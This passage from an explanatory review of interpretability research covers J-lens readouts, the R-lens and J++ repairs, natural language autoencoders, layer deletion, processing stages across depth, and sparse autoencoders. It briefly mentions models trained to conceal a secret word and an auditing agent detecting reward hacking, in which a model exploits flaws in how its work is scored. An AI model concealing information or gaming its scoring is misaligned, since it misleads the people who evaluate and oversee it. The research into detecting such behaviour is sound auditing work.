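A small share of the variance can still have a large effect on the model's output. To test this, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. The researchers then swapped the activation's coordinates along the vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby" and left the rest unchanged. If those two vectors were (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), the swap would turn (3,0,5) into (0,3,5). After the swap, the model answered "Rugby".

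They repeated this across 14 categories, choosing targets that were originally outside the model's ten most likely answers. The swap moved the target into the top five in 88% of trials.

To find each concept's representation without the J-lens, the researchers next recorded the activation after the request "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into a J-space part, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part had only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but swapping along it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder when all changes were scaled to the same size. When the researchers held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values, the effect of the remainder disappeared.

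Part of this result is expected, because the J-lens vectors are defined as directions that tend to raise the scores of particular words, so swapping them should change which word the model says. A second experiment is harder to explain this way. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the vector for "lightning" throughout the user's message. The model said "lightning" only when its answer reached the point of naming the thought. In multi-step reasoning, swapping vectors can also change the answer by changing an intermediate concept that the model never says.

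A word in the readout can still be irrelevant to the task. When the model was given passages in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in its readouts whether it was naming the language, naming a famous author in that language or continuing the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language it named and changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. As with probes, only an intervention can show whether the information in a J-lens readout matters for a given behaviour.

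### Early layers and two repairs

In roughly the first third of a model, J-lens readouts are mostly noise, and in the last few layers they only give the next token. *U-Space* (2026), which applies the lens to a model's uncertainty, therefore reads every model at two-thirds of its depth. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues could not tell whether early layers lack the kind of content the lens reads in middle layers or whether the lens fails to read it.

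Later work suggests that the lens is at least partly at fault. A derivative that passes backwards through dozens of layers can accumulate errors. Blank and colleagues (2026), in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, changed three rules in that backward calculation:

- The normalisation factor counts as a constant.
- The nonlinear function in each MLP counts as a fixed multiplier. Swish(z), for example, equals z times a number between 0 and 1, and the calculation ignores that this number also depends on z.
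- When two quantities multiply each other, as in SwiGLU, each gets half the credit. For 2 × 3 = 6, ordinary derivatives would credit each factor with 6, for a total of 12.

The resulting R-lens often found relevant words at much earlier layers than the J-lens. On "Jordan" in "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the R-lens showed "basketball" at layer 4, but the J-lens did not until layer 20. On "sushi" in a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens at layer 14. For the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, and the J-lens never found the word at that position. These early readings fit findings from other methods that early layers join word pieces and look up facts about names. Most of the concepts also appear later, so the R-lens is more useful for tracking when a model computes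 something than for finding out whether it does.

The R-lens no longer uses true derivatives, which makes it less clear what its scores mean. Blank and colleagues therefore tested its directions on 30 multi-step questions. In nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate concept reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction. The R-lens had no advantage in recovering intermediate words on the smallest models, and its advantage was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. That model uses several mixed residual streams, as in the *mHC* design, so the researchers also had to hold its mixing coefficients fixed.

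Anthropic published another fix, the J++ lens, in October 2026. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, observed that some token positions contribute very noisy derivatives to the average. The J++ lens groups the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard clusters with poor readouts. It also adopts the R-lens rules and filters out spurious tokens. Since the result is still one matrix per layer, it can replace the J-lens directly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens, but they present the work as preliminary.

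Neither repair removes the restriction to single tokens. The concept of a prompt injection, for example, appears as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to combine. Barez and colleagues point out that "photo" alone could belong to "photoperiodism" or to something quite different. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues propose an extension to phrases, and *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses the same problem. Even with a complete vocabulary, a list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" would not show how the model relates the three.

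### Replications and objections

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), whom Anthropic invited to comment, consider what the results might imply about consciousness. The paper they discuss takes no position on subjective experience. They exchanged several rounds of questions with one of its authors in May and June 2026, and the paper changed partly in response.

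*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* is the most detailed technical assessment. The reviewer accepts that models store intermediate results in a shared working memory, and that the J-lens gives useful but imperfect access to it. The reviewer and colleagues fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, using only 25 passages. The results on typos and on prompts in other languages replicated. Swapping words in the model's reports had a weak effect in the expected direction. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, and the reviewer suspects that experimental errors or the weaker model may explain why.

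The reviewer also raises another explanation for the effect of swaps on factual questions. In the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", if the vectors for "France" and "Paris" both contain a general French component, swapping "France" for another country also swaps part of the answer. The effect would then not require a separate step from country to capital. The Anthropic team responded by comparing swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer. If a shared component explained the effect, both swaps should start working at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier in the model, which persuaded the reviewer. On Qwen, however, swapping the answer worked better throughout, so the shared component may well explain the results for the easier facts in that test.

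According to the review, most of the J-lens's improvement over the logit lens comes from including later positions, since versions that measure effects only on the current position did just slightly better than the logit lens in the tests. This makes sense for a word like "basketball", which is unlikely to follow "Jordan" immediately but may well come up later. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues answered that even the single-position version gives visibly better readouts than the logit lens in earlier layers, an improvement that their tests did not capture well.

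*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports more negative results. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. This is partly because the J-lens is weak at predicting the next token, but it also lost on a test that its theory predicts it should win. Too few passages is an unlikely explanation, since increasing the number from 30 to 150 made little difference, and ten were enough to beat both other lenses on Sonnet 4.5. Perhaps small models have less of the structure that the J-lens reads. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues studied large models and left open how their findings depend on size.

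A J-lens can be fitted to a large model with modest compute. The reviewer's team fitted one to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight GPUs, using four passages, and *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* provides one for a model of about 950 billion parameters. Interpreting the output is harder. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues report that they cannot make sense of some readouts and have not measured how often this happens. The reviewer expects many false positives and recommends using the J-lens to generate hypotheses about a model's behaviour, not to confirm them.

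A model's vocabulary can affect what researchers find. Qwen has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, and the reviewer's team noticed that several tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared on ambiguous sentences, such as puns and crossword clues. Steering against these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun, although ablating them had little effect. An English-based model may have the same concept, but researchers cannot use the J-lens to name it if the model has no token for it.

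### Models that describe activations in words

A language model can describe an activation in whole sentences rather than a single token. The simplest version uses the model itself without further training. Patchscopes (2024) gives the model a prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?" and replaces the activation at the question mark with the one under study. If the model continues the pattern, its output names what the activation represents. But Barez and colleagues warn that inserting an activation from elsewhere can put the model in a state unlike any it encountered in training, which can distort the answer.

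LatentQA instead trains a second model to answer questions about activations. Each training example consists of an activation, a question and the correct answer. In one example, the activation comes from a prompt that tells the model to evoke "a brief sense of triumphant hubris", the question is how the assistant will craft its responses, and the answer describes a self-assured tone. Activation oracles, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in December 2025, extend this approach with more varied training questions, so that the second model has less opportunity to memorise superficial links between activations and answers.

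The researchers know the text behind each training activation, so they can check the describer's answers. However, a describer can answer correctly without reading the answer from the activation. For example, suppose the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the activation contains a trace of these words but the model has not yet identified the animal as a spider. A capable describer could reconstruct the prompt, infer the animal itself and answer "spider". Barez and colleagues cite recent studies that found such shortcuts to be severe and widespread in existing describers.

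Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for questions with known answers. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a text z, and the reconstructor sees only the text and produces an estimate of the activation. Reinforcement learning trains them together to reduce the average of

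‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

where the double bars stand for the length of the difference between the two vectors. At first the texts are uninformative and the estimates poor. As Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes, the texts become more informative as the reconstruction improves.

The raw similarity between an activation and its reconstruction can look better than it is, because activations from unrelated texts often resemble each other too. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore measures the similarity to mismatched activations as a floor, and rescales the score:

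(similarity − floor) / (1 − floor)

If the similarity is 0.9 but mismatched pairs already reach 0.8, the rescaled score is only 0.5.

Models trained to conceal a secret word allow a more direct test, since researchers know the right answer. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of each modified model and used an NLA to describe the difference. For most of the models, the description revealed the word. The researchers also used NLAs to describe combinations of activations that form an analogy, like "king − man + woman". The descriptions mostly named the target of the analogy but rarely mentioned the subtracted word, so they left out part of how the vector was made.

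A description can be false even when the reconstruction is good. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training only requires a text to identify the activation. In an extreme case, a verbalizer could write "chess" for every activation about rugby and "rugby" for every activation about chess. The reconstructor could learn this code and recover each activation perfectly, even though every description is wrong. Such a reversal is unlikely because the verbalizer begins as a language model that has learned normal English. But the training objective does not rule out smaller inventions, such as a made-up name or detail in an otherwise accurate text.

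*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found two patterns in NLA output: claims about a text's general theme have more support than specific ones, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that appear once. Readers can use both as rules of thumb.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to training the reconstructor to give a single best estimate of the activation. Suppose one description fits activations near 0, and another fits activations that are −1 or +1 equally often. The best single estimate is 0 for both, so training can't reward the verbalizer for distinguishing them. The paper's alternative, Flow-NLA, trains the reconstructor to model the whole range of activations that fit a description. On Qwen, Gemma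 and Apertus models, Flow-NLA remained as useful as ordinary NLAs, and invented content grew more slowly during training.

NLAs can express relationships between concepts, which a list of tokens cannot, but they need far more training than a J-lens and their output can include fabricated details. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared the two by giving them to an AI agent that audits other models. According to *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, the J-lens did about as well as NLAs in some settings, but much worse at detecting unexpected switches of language and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The reviewer was not certain that the reference answers were correct, because those answers themselves depended on NLAs.

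## What do layers at different depths do?

J-lens readouts change with depth, which suggests that early, middle and late layers have different functions, but the changes may also reflect what the lens can decode. Researchers can also study layers by removing or reordering them and seeing how the model's output changes.

### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted individual layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They deleted a layer by setting everything it adds to the residual stream to zero, and swapped two layers by running the later one first. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token, unless the change was near the start or the end. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined every model's predictions,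 which became extremely uncertain. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, but not in GPT-2.

Suppose the first of two neighbouring layers adds f(x) when its input is x, and the second adds g(x). The three cases are then

normal: x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))

swapped: x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))

deleted: x + g(x)

Swapping two layers barely changes the result if neither layer's output depends much on whether the other has already run, while deleting a layer removes its output entirely. In the middle of the models, swaps did less harm than deletions. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that the order of some operations doesn't matter, though they say it needs more experiments.

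Order matters in the two-number model with Rome and Paris. If the MLP ran before attention, its neuron would read 0 and add nothing. Attention would then add (0,1), and the two cities would tie at 1 instead of Paris winning by 3 to 0. The swapping results suggest that neighbouring middle layers rarely depend on each other this strongly on ordinary text. But later components can partly make up for a missing one, so a layer may have been contributing even if deleting it does little damage.

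### Four proposed stages

From these results and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed that models work in four stages, which they call detokenization, feature engineering, prediction ensembling and residual sharpening.

Early layers join word pieces together, a process called detokenization. Attention in these layers goes mostly to the last few tokens, and it reaches further back as depth increases.

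During feature engineering, layers work out what words mean in context. Lad and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river and in one about a robbery. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle of the model and then fell. The logit lens showed no confident prediction of the next token before about halfway, so the meaning seemed to be available before the model used it to predict, though the logit lens is least reliable at these depths.

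Prediction ensembling starts around halfway through the model, where the logit lens readouts begin to approach the final output. Lad and colleagues found that "prediction neurons", which strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, start to appear at about the same depth. They identified these neurons from the weights by multiplying each neuron's output vector by the unembedding and looking for a few large positive values among many small ones. The share of such neurons peaked at about 85% of the model's depth. In GPT-2 XL, probes on groups of these neurons predicted whether the next token would end in "-ing" better than probes on single neurons, and sometimes better than the model itself. This shows that the neurons carry complementary information, but the model may not combine it as the probe does.

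In the last layers, neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber prediction neurons, which raise them. Lad and colleagues call this stage residual sharpening because it seems to remove unlikely candidates. When they ran a block of five layers from the second half of a model twice, its predictions became more confident.

They describe the borders between stages as approximate. Several stages can overlap in one layer, and individual tokens may not follow the average pattern.

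### Three bands in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* divides a much larger model into three bands. In Sonnet 4.5, the early band extends to about 38% of the model's depth and the middle band to about 92%, and the remaining layers form an output band. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared the J-lens vectors of each pair of layers, checking whether tokens with similar vectors in one layer also had similar vectors in the other. The layers fell into three blocks, and four other measures changed at about the same depths:

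| Measure | Early band | Middle band | Output band |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the readout includes the model's next token | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| How far a few tokens stand out from the rest | Near zero | High | Falls |
| How often the same word stays on top at nearby positions | Near chance | Highest | Falls towards chance |
| Share of the residual stream's dimensions that the lens vectors span | Small | Most | Rises again |

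The second measure is excess kurtosis. It is zero if the tokens' scores follow a bell curve, as random noise might, and large if a few tokens score far above the others.

The borders are less exact than they look. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues examined 25 evenly spaced layers, each about 4% of the model's depth apart. They note that this spacing makes the transitions look sharper, and that some models change more gradually.

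In the middle band, the next MLP block amplifies J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, while in the early band it amplifies both about equally.

Even within the middle band, the same concept can have different effects at different depths. In one experiment, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower implied France, and the model had to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the J-lens vector for "France" between 75% and 92% of the model's depth made it less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Removing the vector between 38% and 54% hardly affected naming the country described, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different one. The concept therefore seems to help suppress the word in the earlier layers when the model has to avoid it, and to help produce the word in the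 later layers.

But the measures used to locate the borders depend on the J-lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that the first border may therefore only mark where the lens starts to work.

### When the model settles on one meaning

To check the 38% border without the lens, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model a word that was partly one country and partly another. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a mixture of two embeddings:

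α × (embedding of country A) + (1 − α) × (embedding of country B)

They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and raised α gradually from 0 to 1. At each layer, they measured how far the activation h(α) had moved from the one for pure B to the one for pure A:

share = (h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖²

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A, and it would equal α if a layer only passed on the mixture. In the early layers, it was roughly equal to α. From about 38% of the depth, it stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched abruptly at some value of α, so the model by then represented one of the two countries rather than a mixture.

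An average share of ½ could mean that every activation is halfway between the two countries, or that half are at one country and half at the other. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore looked at individual sentences for the most ambiguous mixtures. In early layers, most shares were near ½. By about halfway through the model, the shares for the J-space part of the activation were mostly near 0 or 1, while many of the shares for the rest of the activation were still near ½. Deeper in the middle band, the shares for both parts had split towards 0 and 1.

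The change happened over a range of layers. To measure it, the researchers recorded how much α had to rise for the share to go from 10% to 90%. The required rise is 0.8 for a layer that only passes on the mixture. In Sonnet 4.5, it fell steeply between about 21% and 42% of the way through the model.

Many small steps can produce such a sharp switch. Suppose each layer changes the share s to 3s² − 2s³, which leaves 0, ½ and 1 unchanged and moves every other share towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. A share of 0.40 then becomes 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03 over five layers. The measurements look more like this gradual process than like a single decisive layer at 38%.

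The experiment is evidence, independent of the J-lens, that something changes in this part of the model. But it covers only single-token country names, and the model never receives a blend of two embeddings in normal use.

### Two peaks in an 80-layer model

Studies with probes show a less orderly pattern. *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) trained probes on every layer of two Llama models, using short texts such as "A church and organ". In the smaller, 28-layer model, the results mostly fit a steady rise in abstraction with depth. The probes best read properties of a single object, such as whether an apple is edible, in layers 2–7. They best read relations between two objects in layers 8–12, and analogies between two pairs, such as seed is to tree as egg is to chicken, in layers 10–15.

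In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, relations and analogies peaked in layers 12–16 and again in layers 25–33, with a clear dip between. All four experiments on texts with these showed the same pattern, most clearly in what the attention and MLP blocks added to the residual stream.

Bogdan also added about 100 words of filler after the short text and probed the activation at the last word. Information about the opening words was strongest there around layer 35, close to the second peak. Bogdan speculates that the model may first interpret each phrase and then build a separate account of the whole text, or that it may use the wider context to revise its first interpretation of the phrase.

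*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* reports that the same model's J-lens band starts at layer 34, after both peaks. A probe can therefore detect whether two objects are related well before the J-lens gives coherent readings. The start of a J-lens band may mark where information takes a form the lens can put into words, rather than where the model first computes meaning. But Bogdan tested only one model of this size and did not test whether the model uses the information the probes detect.

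### Do correct answers appear only at the end?

Gao (2026) argues in *MechLens* that factual answers emerge abruptly in the final layer. Gao took 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods, and used the logit lens at every layer to check whether the first token of the correct answer ranked in the top ten. The share of correct answers whose first token never reached the top ten at any intermediate layer ranged across the models tested from 26.8% in Mistral 7B to 93.4% in Pythia 6.9B.

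In these percentages, an answer counts as late whether it enters the top ten only at the final layer or never enters it. The second outcome may be common. Gao used base models, which have not been trained as assistants, and the three with reported scores ranked the correct answer above the false ones on only 19–22% of the questions.

For example, suppose a model's final layer ranks the correct answer in the top ten for 20 questions out of 100, and for 14 of those 20 the answer was already in the top ten in an earlier layer. Gao's measure would put the share of late answers at 86%, but only 6 of the 20 answers, or 30%, first appeared in the final layer.

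One control test shows the same problem. Pythia and Gemma can't classify the sentiment of a text without examples, and the measure classified 100% of both models' answers on that task as late. Gao excluded the two models from the comparison for that reason, but they may also be unable to answer many of the factual questions.

Gao also argues that a weak lens doesn't explain the result, because the tuned lens gave almost the same figure on Qwen 2.5 7B as the logit lens (85.7% and 85.9%). However, the tuned lens imitates the model's final output, so it shouldn't rank the correct answer highly if the model doesn't. The figure also fell to 37.3% in the version of Qwen trained to follow instructions, perhaps because that version gives the correct answer more often.

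Google DeepMind's classifier could identify an athlete's sport from Pythia's early layers at the position of the athlete's name. The sport reached the end of the prompt only in later layers, so part of the delay at that position is real. But Gao's figures don't show that models compute facts late. A better measure would include only questions where the final layer ranks the correct answer in the top ten.

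### Are the deeper layers fully used?

If a model can lose a middle layer with little damage, it may have more layers than it needs. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites Gromov and colleagues, among others, who skipped, folded or merged layers with little effect on many tasks. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) asked whether language models use their depth efficiently. According to *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), they found that the second half of a model's layers adds much less to the residual stream than the first half, and concluded that later layers do no fundamentally new computation.

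*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that most layers in language models are similar to each other. They don't form more abstract features from those of the layer before, although the ability to form such features is one traditional reason for building deep networks. Extra layers can still improve predictions by refining the same result a little further.

However, the size of a layer's contribution is a poor measure of its importance, since even the small J-space part of an activation can determine what a model reports. Removing part of an activation can also damage performance on harder tasks while barely changing average accuracy on ordinary text. When Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, across a range of middle layers, most next-token predictions on ordinary text stayed the same. But the strongest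 version of this ablation reduced accuracy to almost zero on questions that need an unstated intermediate step.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much later layers depend on earlier ones while a model solves maths problems. They skipped one layer, s, and measured how much this changed the update of a later layer, l, meaning the vector it adds to the residual stream:

disturbance = ‖normal update of l − update of l without s‖ / ‖normal update of l‖

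If we remove attention from the two-number model, the MLP's update changes from (−1,2) to (0,0), so the disturbance is 1. In Qwen3 8B, skipping middle layers caused the largest disturbances, even when Zhang and colleagues skipped a layer only while the model processed the prompt. They report the same general pattern in four other models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

Researchers trained a probe to recognise the pattern ABBA in sequences such as "cat dog dog cat", then tested it on different words, such as "oil pig pig oil". The probe transferred best when it read the updates of middle layers, where the individual words were harder to identify. The middle layers seem to represent the pattern separately from the words that form it.

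These results don't necessarily contradict Lad and colleagues' finding that the middle layers are the safest to delete, because a deletion can change what many later layers add without changing the most likely next token. The two studies also used different tasks, and Zhang and colleagues note that benchmarks with multi-step problems are more sensitive to such interventions. Much of a model's depth may be unnecessary for an average token but still matter for a hard problem.

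Models might use more layers on harder problems. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* tests this on relational reasoning problems of varying difficulty. Among pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters, it finds some evidence of this in some of the larger ones. The evidence is strongest in GPT-2 and Pythia models that were trained further on the task with few constraints. These models reached plausible answers in earlier layers on easy problems and used more layers overall to combine information. When the training also had to preserve general language ability, the models didn't reach plausible answers earlier on easy problems, so how a model uses its depth depends partly on its training.

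Reasoning models can also solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps before answering, because each new token gives them another pass through all the layers. The J-space ablation reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on school maths problems much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the written steps replace results the model would otherwise have to hold internally. A model that reasons in writing may therefore need less depth for each token, even on a difficult problem.

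### Where the borders fall in other models

The end of the middle band is much more consistent across models than its start. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* chose bands for four open models based on how the J-lens behaved, before looking at how well any method performed in them. The percentages below give each band's position as a share of the model's layers, with Sonnet 4.5 for comparison.

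| Model | J-lens band | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Layers 4–29 of 32 | 13% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Layers 6–44 of 48 | 13% | 92% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Layers 8–59 of 64 | 13% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Layers 34–75 of 80 | 43% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not given as layer numbers | 38% | 92% |

All five bands end at 91–94% of the depth, because every model has to turn its last vector into scores for the next token. The starts range from 13% to 43%. The bands start latest in Sonnet 4.5 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but size is not the only reason for the differences. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) uses layers 19–30 of Llama 3.1 8B as its band, which puts the start at 59% instead of 13%. "The middle layers" can therefore refer to quite different parts of a model, depending on how researchers choose the borders.

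A J-lens band also contains computation that the J-lens can't read. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* studies when Llama 3.1 8B adopts a value it sees in an arithmetic problem. The experiment swapped parts of the activations in layers 19–30 between runs where the model adopted the value and runs where it didn't. Swapping only the J-space part left the adoption rate at about 45–47%. Swapping only the remainder reduced it to zero, as did swapping the whole activation.

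## What are the right units: neurons or learned features?

Deleting a layer shows whether it matters, but not what happens inside it. To explain a layer, researchers first have to choose which units to describe. One option is the layer's MLP neurons, of which Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 per layer. Around 2023, many researchers decided that single neurons were too muddled to study and began training a second network to find cleaner units, called features. In 2026 several groups went back to neurons, and researchers disagree about how much this helps explain the deeper layers.

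### Why researchers gave up on neurons

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two discouraging results. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic rated the neurons of a one-layer model on a scale that went up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write descriptions of neurons, then tested how well the descriptions predicted the neurons' activations. By their most generous measure, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable. The method worked poorly on larger models, and OpenAI suggested that later layers might be harder to explain.

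*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists further reasons. Representations seemed to change from layer to layer, so learning to read the neurons of layer 10 might not help with layer 20. Facts also seemed to be spread over many neurons, as Google DeepMind had found for facts about which sport an athlete plays.

Superposition would explain why single neurons often respond to unrelated things. If models do store features in superposition, researchers should look for the directions in activation space that represent those features rather than study single neurons.

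### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features. The idea comes from sparse coding, which Barez and colleagues trace back to the 1990s. If x is an activation, such as the residual-stream vector at one token, an encoder computes a list f of feature strengths and a decoder turns the list back into an estimate of x:

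f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

estimate(x) = W_dec f + b_pre

The list f is much longer than x, often by a factor of eight or more. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and b_pre is a fixed offset. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of

‖x − estimate(x)‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction loss, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The columns of W_dec usually have length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty to almost nothing by making every f tiny and every column long.

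Suppose x is (3,4) and the SAE has three features, with directions (1,0), (0,1) and (0.6,0.8). It can rebuild x exactly from the first two features, with strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with strength 5. The penalty is 7λ in the first case and 5λ in the second, so training favours the single feature. After training, researchers look at the texts on which a feature is active and try to name it, often with a language model's help.

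The penalty also distorts the strengths. If a single feature has true strength a, the SAE minimises (a − f)² + λf, which gives f = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the SAE records a strength of 5 as 4.8 and any strength below 0.2 as zero. Later variants avoid this shrinkage. A TopK SAE has no penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, sets strengths below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. Large dictionaries also tend to lose their general features. Matryoshka SAEs address this by training nested dictionaries, so that the first thousand features, say, have to reconstruct the activation reasonably well without the rest.

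### From one layer to production models

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons of their one-layer model. They studied one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail and found many that no single neuron represented, including features for Arabic script and DNA sequences. A year later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 34 million features. The Golden Gate Bridge feature came from this work. On a typical token, fewer than 300 features were active, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, about five sixths of the way through its layers.

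The two large dictionaries each covered only one layer, but open collections now cover every layer of smaller models. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope does this for two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and its successor extends the approach to Gemma 3. Llama Scope covers Llama 3.1 8B. Its smaller dictionaries have 32,768 features at each layer, or eight for each of the 4,096 dimensions in the model's residual stream.

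These numbers don't show how many features each layer really has, because researchers choose the dictionary size and usually give every layer the same one. The evidence on interpretability is more direct but comes from small models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) had a language model describe the features of Pythia models and scored the descriptions. SAE features scored clearly better than alternatives such as principal components in the early layers, but the advantage shrank in later ones. Cunningham and colleagues could not tell whether SAEs work less well in later layers or the scoring is at fault. One possible problem with the scoring is that the descriptions were based on the texts that activate a feature, while a feature near the output may be easier to describe by the tokens it promotes.

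### Splitting, absorption and unstable features

One feature often splits into several when the dictionary is larger. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three features in its place, one that responded to letters, one to digits, and one to strings that encode ordinary text. All of these features may be real, but if so, their number depends on the size of the dictionary as well as on the model.

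Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as (1,0) and whatever is specific to "snake" as (0,1), so the activation on "snake" is (1,1). Using both features incurs a penalty of 2λ. If the SAE instead learns one feature that points along (1,1), its strength is √2 and the penalty is about 1.41λ. The "starts with S" feature then does not activate on "snake". A researcher who sees it activate on "sun", "salt" and "seven" would describe it as a detector for the letter S, and would not learn from these examples that it fails on some words.

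Two SAEs can also learn different features because they started from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, using the same data but different seeds, and found that only about 30% of the features matched. Many features also never become active, including about 65% of those in the largest dictionary trained on Claude 3 Sonnet.

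There may be no single correct list of features. A model could represent Michael Jordan as a sum of directions for basketball, Chicago and so on, and an SAE could learn either a feature for each of those attributes or a single feature for Jordan. Either would reconstruct the activation, but counting both would count the same content twice. Finding features that look sensible is not enough to settle such questions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that SAEs can give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights.

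Every SAE leaves part of the activation unreconstructed. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, calculated that replacing the real activation at just one layer with an SAE's estimate usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. OpenAI reported a figure of one tenth for GPT-4. Studying a circuit of SAE features requires SAEs at several layers at once, which can make the model's predictions even worse.

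Bushnaq argued that many papers hid this by reporting the change in prediction loss on a linear scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. As a rough illustration, if loss were proportional to compute to the power −0.05, the first rise would correspond to about 300 times less compute ((2.0/1.5)²⁰ ≈ 315) and the second to about 8 times less. Leo Gao agreed in a reply that researchers should measure the damage in terms of compute, but wanted a second measure of how well people can explain when a feature is active. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the right conversion to compute is hard to find, and that SAEs might be useful even with a large error.

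### A fairer comparison with neurons

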